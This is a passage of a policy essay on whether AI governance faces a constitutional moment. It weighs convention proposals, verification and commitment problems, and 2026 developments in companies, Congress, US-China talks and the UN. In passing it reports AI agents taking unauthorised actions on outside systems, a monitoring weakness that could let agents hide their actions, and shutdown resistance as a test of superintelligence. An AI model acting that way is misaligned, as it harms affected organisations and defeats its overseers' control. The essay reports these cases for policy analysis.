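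The threshold would thus partly replace the crisis that prompted renegotiation in earlier cases. But Shays' Rebellion frightened the people in Massachusetts who had been blocking a convention, whereas a panel's announcement would hurt nobody. It could change leaders' expectations only if they trusted the panel. In his plan for an AGI project, MacAskill himself thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet than to believe an intelligence explosion is a real possibility.

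The panel might also disagree about whether AI had crossed the threshold. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites an older survey of AI researchers in which the median date for human-level AI ranged from the mid-2050s to the late 2060s, depending on the wording of the question. The panel would have better evidence than people forecasting a date, but its members would still have to agree on what the threshold meant. Companies that stood to lose a month's work would have a strong incentive to lobby them. A government might also sign the pledge because it thought the threshold was decades away, then refuse to honour it.

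### Would they act before one side's lead was decisive?

*AGI and World Government* (MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2026) describes how a lead in AI could become permanent. The first project to build AGI might use it to develop far more capable systems, automate most of the economy, build an army of machines and stop anyone else from catching up. The paper calls this scenario speculative. Whether it happens depends on how fast progress is, how long it lasts, and whether the project can manage without outside suppliers.

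Even if a lead could be worth that much, MacAskill argues that the United States might pause because charging ahead would invite theft, interruptions to the supply of chips and even a pre-emptive attack. Leaders might also fear a change that could affect their own position in unpredictable ways. These reasons are plausible while other countries can still do damage, but become less so as the lead grows.

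A country that pauses also gives up more as AI speeds up research. If the United States is three months ahead and pauses for a month while its rivals do not, it loses a third of its lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, a century of technological progress could take a decade. At that rate, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. A government willing to pause at the beginning might therefore refuse a few months later.

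An advance pledge is meant to solve this problem, but it needs enforcement too. MacAskill suggests that AI researchers could agree among themselves to stop working if the United States broke its pledge. He also admits that the convention would probably come too late if the intelligence explosion took only days or weeks, though he expects the explosion to take several months or a few years.

### Can each side check that the other has stopped?

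MacAskill requires other countries to pause "verifiably" but does not explain how to verify a pause. Inspecting frontier AI should be easier in one respect than inspecting atomic energy would have been in 1946. Training the largest models takes very large data centres, whose locations are hard to hide, so inspectors would reveal fewer targets for attack than they would have in the Soviet Union. Checking what happens inside the data centres is harder, because an inspector who can tell whether a company is training a new model may also learn how to copy it.

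Some technology already helps with this. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, points to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which lets outsiders confirm what software Apple's servers run without exposing users' data. But Apple controls the machines and wants to pass this check. A government that wanted to cheat could show inspectors the machines that follow the rules and train on others, or make progress through experiments too small to attract attention.

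A short pause is particularly hard to police. Suppose inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of catching a secret training run in any week. Their chance of catching it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent, over four weeks and 93 per cent over twelve. A cheat also gains less in four weeks than in twelve, so a government with a long lead might accept the risk of a rival cheating undetected, but one with a lead of a month or two probably would not.

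### Would the agreement survive a shift in power?

Even a verified agreement faces a commitment problem if one party will soon be much stronger. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explain how such problems can lead to conflict that both sides would rather avoid.

Suppose that a leading state and its rival can share benefits worth 100 units a year for five years. They have equal bargaining power today, but both expect the leader to have nine tenths of it from next year. They sign a treaty to divide the benefits equally. From the second year, the leader can break the treaty and take 90, so the rival expects

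50 + (4 × 10) = 90 units over five years.

The rival can instead confront the leader now, for instance by cutting off its chip supply or sabotaging its data centres. If confrontation stops the shift in power but destroys a fifth of the benefits every year, each side gets 40 a year.

| Outcome over five years | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the treaty | 250 | 250 |
| The leader breaks it after one year | 410 | 90 |
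| The rival confronts the leader now | 200 | 200 |

Both sides prefer a lasting treaty to confrontation, but the rival has no reason to believe that this one will last, so it chooses confrontation. The leader cannot prevent this by conceding more at the start, because even if it gave up all 100 units in the first year, the rival would get only 100 + 40 = 140.

Powell's main point is that large, rapid shifts in power cause the problem. If the leader's bargaining power rose by only five percentage points a year, the rival would receive 50 + 45 + 40 + 35 + 30 = 200 even if the leader renegotiated every year. The rival would get the same amount from confrontation, so a small extra concession would keep the peace. This is why an intelligence explosion would be much harder to negotiate over than an ordinary change in economic strength.

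A more destructive confrontation would change the rival's choice without making the treaty any stronger. If confrontation destroyed two thirds of the benefits, the rival would get about 83 units from it and would prefer the 90 it expects from a broken treaty. Nuclear weapons might deter an attack in this way, but they would not make the leader keep its promise.

For the treaty to hold in the original example, the rival needs a guarantee of more than 37.5 units in each later year, because 50 + (4 × 37.5) = 200. MacAskill's AGI project includes two measures that might provide one. The founders would spread the data centres across their countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the centres down. If technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could decrypt them without two thirds of the founders.

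These guarantees are the best part of the plan, because they aim to give weaker members something to bargain with after the shift. But half the data centres would be in the United States, whose government could send troops to them. Encryption protects a model's weights only in storage, since anyone running the model needs them in usable form. The Netherlands could refuse to supply the machines that print advanced chips, and Japan and South Korea could withhold other essential equipment, but a country that already had enough chips could hold out for some time. The guarantees might delay a seizure of the project long enough for the other members to respond, but they probably could not prevent one.

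MacAskill also replies that the United States might keep its promises even if nothing forced it to. American allies may well believe this, as Western European governments broadly did after 1945. China has much less reason to believe it, and a promise that depends on American goodwill cannot solve the commitment problem with a rival. His project is therefore more credible as a bargain among allies than as one with China.

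### Is a month long enough to draft it?

The constitutions that Ginsburg and colleagues sampled took an average of 16 months to write. MacAskill argues that most of the drafting for a constitutional convention usually happens before the delegates meet, and that AI could speed up the rest. Albert and Frazier argue that AI could prudently assist with some of the steps in making a national constitution. But they stress that a constitution's authority comes from popular consent, which AI cannot supply by writing faster.

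Advance drafting worked for the voting rules of 1945, but it did not prepare the delegates for atomic weapons. Some of the subjects MacAskill most wants a convention to handle are ones nobody has thought of yet. He prefers a single convention to separate talks on space, weapons and digital rights because treaties on these subjects would affect one another and a general forum could take up new subjects as they arose. But each extra subject gives somebody another reason to refuse, and a month leaves little time to trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another.

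Ratification is a bigger difficulty. The US Senate took 32 days after the signing to approve even the well-prepared UN Charter, which is longer than the pause MacAskill proposes. If development resumed when the convention ended, power could shift while legislatures were still debating, and the leading country might no longer want the treaty its delegates had signed. Governments could extend the pause until ratification, and MacAskill hopes that one month might lead to more. But the leading country would have to give up more in a longer pause, which is why he chose a month.

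He regards regulating each subject immediately as the strongest alternative to his plan. Regulators would lack the better information and AI assistance that delegates might have later, but the approach would not depend on a threshold, a pause or a single month of talks. It may not be easy either, because the gap between AI development and government policy is already growing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*.

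### How AI differs from 1787 and 1945

| | 1787 | 1945 | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Hamilton proposed a convention seven years earlier, and Madison prepared for about a year | American officials drafted in earnest for more than three years | Researchers have published proposals since 2023 |
| What the parties shared | A language, a recent war and a Congress | An enemy they were still fighting | Long alliances in the West, rivalry between the United States and China |
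| Whose consent mattered most | Thirteen states, later nine | Five great powers | The United States, China and the countries that supply chip-making equipment |
| Who controlled the thing at issue | State governments held the power to tax | Governments held the armies | Private companies own most frontier models |
| Who expected to gain | Large and small states knew their interests, but not who would settle the West | American strength was clear, but few people knew of the atomic bomb | Many expect the United States to lead, but not by how much or for how long |

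The small number of essential parties is the most encouraging entry in the table. An agreement between two superpowers and a few suppliers could cover most of the frontier, whereas the framers of 1787 needed nine states. MacAskill also argues that the West distrusts China less than it distrusted the Soviet Union after the founding of the UN. The years before the founding are a fairer comparison, because that is when the great powers wrote the Charter. They were then allies who needed one another to win a war, and the United States and China have no comparable common enemy. AI might become one if both governments came to see the technology itself as the danger.

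Uncertainty about who will gain could also help, but only if it lasts. In the earlier two-party example, a party sure to win the first election chose power sharing only because it expected many more elections. A state that thinks the first winner will keep power permanently has no later contests to plan for, so the possibility of a decisive lead removes much of the reason to write fair rules. As MacAskill suggests, leaders may be less certain about their own future within their countries, and that could be a better basis for compromise.

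Private ownership of frontier AI has no close parallel in either earlier settlement. Governments that promised troops at San Francisco had armies to provide them, but a president who promised to pause frontier AI would have to get companies to stop, through law, pressure or their own agreement. Stanger argues that these companies are already writing a constitution by default, because one company may train a model, own the infrastructure and change the terms of access without asking anyone.

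She also doubts that companies can build lasting checks on themselves. Facebook created an Oversight Board in 2020 to review its content decisions, and the board's funding eventually exceeded $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended the company's fact-checking and rewrote its speech rules without consulting or warning the board. Hall's proposed outside board would face the same problem unless the company had no way to dismiss its members or change their powers.

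Allen and Stanger both compare today's AI companies to the East India Company, which governed millions of people before the British state took over. Forethought expects a similar but much faster takeover. Governments have more physical power than companies and can monitor them, so a government would probably step in if a private firm came close to AGI. MacAskill and Hadshar fear that it would do so hastily and without involving other countries. Private ownership may therefore be a temporary obstacle, but a sudden takeover by one state could end the chance of an international agreement.

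The earlier settlements also assumed that people could judge those who governed them, a condition Rost calls cognitive comparability. He assesses the idea of giving a superintelligent AI limited authority to govern against six requirements, including accountability and people's ability to correct or shut down the system. He finds structural failures on four of the six. He thinks better design might limit the AI's remit and make the institution more resilient, but he sees no such remedy when citizens cannot follow the reasons for a decision, or when they remain permanently less capable than the system governing them. None of the plans above gives an AI formal authority, but delegates who relied on one to draft treaties or check compliance would face a milder version of the same problem.

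### The danger of settling too much too early

A lasting agreement could also be a bad one. In the essays on AI as a constitutional moment, a period of rapid change is the wrong time to decide what a good society is, and the goal during it is to avoid catastrophe, keep power dispersed and leave people able to deliberate slowly afterwards. MacAskill's list for a one-month convention includes the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space, which are questions people might later wish they had left open.

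Forethought warns against allocating votes in an AGI project by population, because a country might create huge numbers of digital citizens and take control. Fixing each country's share prevents this, but the shares may eventually bear no relation to the number of people they represent. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge this tension. They are less convincing when they play down the exclusion of most countries. They say that moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while including all of humanity adds only about one more. That arithmetic may measure the diversity of views in the project, but it doesn't measure how the remaining billions would be treated.

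The proposed remedy is an interim agreement. The draft treaty for the AGI project would require permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat also began with an interim agreement, signed in 1964, which gave the United States about 61 per cent of the shares. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped any member's vote at 40 per cent. But other countries' use of satellites was growing, so the American share was likely to fall anyway. In an intelligence explosion, the leading country's power might grow throughout the interim period, leaving the others much weaker at the second negotiation than at the first.

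Waiting is also risky. Hall argues that AI companies have to be constrained before they can outthink their regulators, because it may be impossible to bind them afterwards. Stanger likewise thinks that what companies build in the next few years will last for generations. She proposes a federation of AI systems run by libraries and other civic institutions. Users could take their data elsewhere, and a local system might close after three years unless its board voted to renew it. She estimates the federation would cost $50 to $75 billion over five years. It would make users less dependent on one provider but do little to restrain a government or company with a decisive lead.

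Some limits are safer to adopt early than others because they are easier to undo. MacAskill suggests that a convention could restrict claims to resources in space to postpone the decision about who should own them. If that restriction proved unwise, governments could lift it. A treaty that divided those resources among today's powers would be much harder to reverse, since every owner would have a reason to defend its share.

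## Are the conditions for renegotiating AI governance present?

By early December 2026, the usual constraints on AI rules had loosened in American politics and, less securely, among the AI companies. They had loosened much less between the United States and China. The United Nations could offer governments a place to meet and a shared account of the evidence, but it had no power over frontier AI developers.

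Critical junctures are specific to an institution, so whether the conditions are present depends on which rules we mean. At present, the company that builds a frontier model mostly decides whether to train and release it. Constitution-scale change would give another body the power to block training or release, a procedure for deciding, and a way to enforce its decisions. Requiring companies to publish safety plans may be useful, but it leaves the decision with them.

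### The companies: pauses without a common rule

Competition normally keeps AI companies from slowing down, because a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. Starting in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about such incidents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In August, OpenAI partly paused training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic announced that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It tightened security, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October, less than two weeks after the incident.

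These pauses are evidence that a leading company can stop briefly and survive. They are weaker evidence that companies could stop together, because each company paused to repair its own systems and no rival promised anything in return.

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic head Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the general aim and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Employees of AI companies also signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. But The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed.

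The companies that agreed with Amodei therefore matched the least demanding of his three steps, an on-site evaluator, which need not slow them down. An agreement on pace would slow them down, and it might also break antitrust law unless a government authorised it, so even willing companies have a reason to wait for the US government.

In a pilot review, the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes. If companies ever agree to pause together, they will need inspectors who can check such claims.

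On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a one-page document with four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an external auditor and board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

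Officials met the signatories again on 3 December and set dates, which CNA lists in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and a committee of each board will aim to meet by then to review compliance. The dates make broken promises easier to notice. But each company hires its own auditor, and the published milestones don't give the auditor the power to hold back a model.

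### The US government: a new Congress and the same president

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that 56 per cent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, and that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. A September AP-NORC poll found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast" (cited in AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

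These polls are good evidence that politicians will pay attention to AI, but poor evidence of what voters would accept. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, so it counted voters angry about electricity bills together with voters afraid of losing control of AI. Neither result shows whether Americans would support a treaty that also bound the United States.

The election changed who controls Congress but left one veto player, the president, in place. If every Democrat backed an AI bill, they would still need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. To override a presidential veto with everyone voting, they would need

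67 − 56 = 11 Republican senators, and 290 − 259 = 31 Republicans in the House.

The Senate has reached majorities of that size on related subjects. In July 2025 it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in November 2026 it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that deals partly with the energy costs of data centres. Both votes were easier than a vote to let a federal official stop a company from training a model would be, since the first preserved existing powers and the second appealed to people who pay for electricity.

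The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would create that larger power. It would require developers to report incidents and submit to independent audits. It would also let the secretary of commerce issue an emergency order suspending the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". The emergency power would change who decides and how the decision is enforced, two of the four elements of constitution-scale change, but only in an emergency, and an ordinary act of Congress could repeal it. Even so, it comes closer to new basic rules than anything in the accord.

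Other members want to go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed barring the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ted Lieu wants companies to maintain a working way to shut down their systems, which the secretary of homeland security could order them to use after certain catastrophes.

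AP finds no consensus on which of these ideas could make it into a final law. One dispute is whether federal rules should override state ones. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding new duties on developers in several areas. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would let stronger state laws survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Obernolte had not signed on to her changes, and she may proceed without him. Democrats also disagree about who should do the work. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take business from their own committees.

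The president's position has changed a little. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him telling a summit of Pacific leaders on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. But in October he had set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton said that companies are responsible when their products break into websites, and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force is considering mandatory incident reports. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House was also considering whether to give the accord legal force.

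The task force has 120 days from 4 October to report, so its findings are due around 1 February. Trahan and another Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, have criticised it, with Trahan objecting that it has no lasting strategy authorised by Congress (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Their doubts are reasonable, because the administration seems to be moving towards knowing more about what companies do, and a government can demand reports for years without gaining the power to stop anything companies do.

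While Congress argued, California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier AI. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects to a proposal that would override state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He plans to reintroduce his own bill, which would require companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems.

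### The United States and China: a channel, but no limits

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. Before their September meeting in Washington, US and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes these exchanges as candid and constructive. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents.

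Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the US and China (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, which arguably met the deadline. It is less clear whether the dialogue has begun the technical work Bessent described. He said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In the more general Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent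 security risks and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", but says the leaders did not go into what superintelligence means.

None of this limits what either country may build. The closest precedent for the warning channel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It gave leaders a way to avoid misunderstandings but left both arsenals intact. A channel can still make later talks easier, because governments that have exchanged honest warnings have some reason to believe each other.

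The rivalry between the United States and China has not eased. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips. In Congress, leaders of both parties support adding chip controls to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. US suspicions that a businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive worked for Chinese intelligence strengthened support for such measures. Beijing called the suspicions groundless. At the September summit, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

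Like Arden in the invented league, he is reluctant because the existing arrangement suits his country. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, according to NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*. The incidents of 2026 embarrassed American companies but did not reduce this lead, so they made the status quo only slightly worse for the government most able to block a change.

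Xi has called for AI development to be a "symphony of international cooperation". A government that is behind in AI has an interest in shared rules, so his support is weak evidence that China would accept rules that included inspections of its own data centres.

### The United Nations, the EU and other bodies

The United Nations has spent 2026 building a common body of evidence. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from every region and published a preliminary report on 1 July, shortly before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation* reports that the panel's main worry about timing is that by the time scientists fully understand an advanced system, it may be too late for effective safeguards. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can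 keep up* (2026) adds that the more than 40 existing governance frameworks are inconsistent and that hardly anyone tests whether they work.

MacAskill's proposed convention needs experts to announce when AI has crossed a threshold, and a trusted panel could help with this. The UN's AI panel has a scientific role but no regulatory one, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*. Its first full assessment is not due until 2027. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels need both scientific independence and political legitimacy, and lose authority when the two are out of balance. Having to declare the start of an intelligence explosion would put both under pressure.

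On 23 September, AI executives briefed the UN Security Council amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, called for governments to license frontier AI. Britain supported global standards, and the United States opposed new international governance structures (Pandey, *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards*, 2026). China called for shared governance.

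At a summit in Barbados in November, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, again asked governments to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He wants it in place by next year, with independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that the framework should rest on common baselines for frontier systems and shared methods of verifying risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). But he leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to get governments to negotiate.

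French President Emmanuel Macron suggested a way to enforce common principles without the Security Council. In a message to the Barbados summit, he said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and he argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). A group of governments with large markets could put real pressure on companies this way, even if the American government refused to join.

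The European Union already has some of that power. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it cannot stop a company from training a model in the United States. In July the Union also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, which suggests that concern about regulating too much is still strong there.

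### Which parts of the machinery exist?

The table applies the six-item capacity test to each level. It describes what existed in early December, and several entries could change within weeks.

| Item | Companies | US government | US and China | UN and other bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenor with standing | The White House | Yes, the president and congressional leaders | Yes, the two presidents | Partly: the UN can invite, but Washington resists |
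| Worked-out draft | A one-page accord | Several rival bills | No public draft | No UN text; the EU has a law |
| Delegates with authority | Yes, chief executives | Yes | Yes, for an informal deal | Weak while Washington rejects the aim |
| Rule that one holdout cannot block | No | Only with two thirds of both chambers | No | No for a treaty that includes both powers |
| Route to ratification | None needed for a promise | Ordinary legislation | For a US treaty, two thirds of the Senate | Separate approval by each state |
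| Means of enforcement | No | Yes, if a bill passes | Export controls, but no agreed inspections | EU fines and market access |

The American government comes closest to meeting the conditions for renegotiation. It has drafts, a forum and courts, and mainly lacks an agreed text and the president's consent. Between the United States and China, Trump and Xi could quickly agree to almost anything, but nobody has given them a public draft of limits that each country could verify the other was following.

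### Disagreement about how soon it matters

Leaders have less reason to give up power now if they think the danger is decades away. In a survey conducted in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute uses a demanding definition of AGI and has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is underestimating progress. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These are different milestones, so the dates do not strictly conflict, but they imply very different deadlines for a treaty.

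The vocabulary has also become less useful. An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most of their communications. The Sanders-Casar bill would ban superintelligence, and its tests for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. So the president can promise to lead the world in superintelligence while legislators propose to ban it, and they may be talking about different systems. A convention triggered by AI crossing an agreed threshold would first need a term that both sides used in the same way.

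### The case that this is a juncture

Within about five months, two leading companies stopped some training and admitted that their agents had acted without permission. Members of both parties drafted binding rules, voters replaced the majority in both chambers, and a president who dislikes regulation set dates for outside audits. The chance that American law would soon let an official halt a frontier model was probably small in June 2026, and it is very likely larger now.

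A few people also control the decisions, as they did in Berlin in January 1933. Trump, Xi, half a dozen chief executives and the leaders of a few committees could together change most of the rules that matter. Some campaigners expect resistance to limits on AI to collapse suddenly. Phil Aroneanu runs Irreplaceable, which has started a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier AI development. He told AP that once the position of those who want no limits breaks, "it's going to break dramatically".

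Some early choices could be hard to reverse even if nobody agrees to a grand settlement. If Congress overrides state laws, states will lose the chance to try stricter rules. If companies choose their own auditors, auditing firms will come to depend on those contracts and lobby to keep them. Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome had large effects that the governments signing it did not foresee, and a clause about auditors or state powers could as well. This is the most persuasive part of the case because it requires only that choices made in 2027 have lasting effects, not that Trump and Xi create a new institution.

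### The case for a near miss, or for ordinary regulation

On a less hopeful reading, the best opportunity came in September and has passed. That month Amodei called for a slower pace, Altman agreed, OpenAI stopped training and the Security Council heard warnings about losing control of AI. The White House then responded to the demand for rules with a page of voluntary promises, and training resumed two days later. As with the 2008 rescue, quick relief removed some of the pressure for reform. Companies can now respond to proposed laws by pointing to their auditors.

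The record does not yet support calling September a near miss, though historians may come to describe it that way. There is some evidence that the White House considered giving the accord legal force, but none that it came close to accepting a binding limit on development. The new Congress has not yet met, so it is too early to say that anyone in the United States has missed the chance.

The stronger alternative explanation is that 2026 is a busy year of ordinary regulation. California, New York, Illinois and the EU each added duties beside the existing rules, and the accord added a voluntary layer. Mahoney and Thelen would expect this kind of layering where defenders of the old arrangement hold strong vetoes. Each layer gives governments more information about what companies are doing, and the combined effect over ten years might be large. But no layer in force in the United States lets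 a public official stop a frontier model before it is trained.

This second reading fits the evidence on international rules better. The US government openly rejects new structures, no public draft exists, and the two leaders have agreed only on a principle and a channel. It is still unclear which reading fits American law. The constraints have loosened enough to make binding federal rules possible, and drafts are ready, but the president can still veto any bill that lacks a two-thirds majority in Congress.

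### What would decide between them

An observation is informative if it would be much more likely under one reading than the other. Suppose that someone thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that American AI rules are at a critical juncture. The companies will probably hire auditors on time in either case, say with a chance of 90 per cent if it is a juncture and 80 per cent if it is not. If they do, the estimate barely moves:

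(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.8) = about 27 per cent.

Now suppose that Trump endorses a law letting an agency halt a dangerous model, and that the chance of this is 40 per cent at a juncture and 5 per cent otherwise. The estimate becomes

(0.25 × 0.4) / (0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.05) = about 73 per cent.

The percentages are invented, but they show why a series of on-time announcements is only weak evidence. The following events would be more informative, and the first few are coming up soon.

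| Event | Would suggest a juncture | Would suggest ordinary regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Trump and Xi's expected meeting at the G20 in Miami, December | A joint text with limits that each side can check | Another statement of principle |
| The accord's deadlines, 31 December and 31 January | Auditors gain the power to delay a release | Auditors report only to the company |
| The task force's report, around 1 February | A recommendation for legal power to halt a model | Mandatory incident reports alone |
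| The FRONTIER Act in the new Congress | The emergency power survives, with many Republican votes | A law on disclosure and audits, or no law |
| Talks on a UN framework, 2027 | The United States negotiates over a draft | Talks continue without it |
| The next pause in training | Several companies stop together under a common rule | One company stops to repair its own systems |

Another serious incident would also be informative, though whom it hurt might matter more than its size. An incident that damaged a foreign company might lead only to more speeches at the UN. Trump's consent is the hardest to get, and an incident would affect him if American voters blamed the White House for it, or if it convinced him he could lose control of systems he regards as a national asset.

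Some of the most important evidence will take years to become available. If binding rules fail in 2027, the vote count will show how close Congress came, but only memoranda and letters can reveal whether the president ever considered signing them. Similar records will be needed to establish what two leaders said during their hour-long talk in Shenzhen, because their governments' accounts differ slightly.
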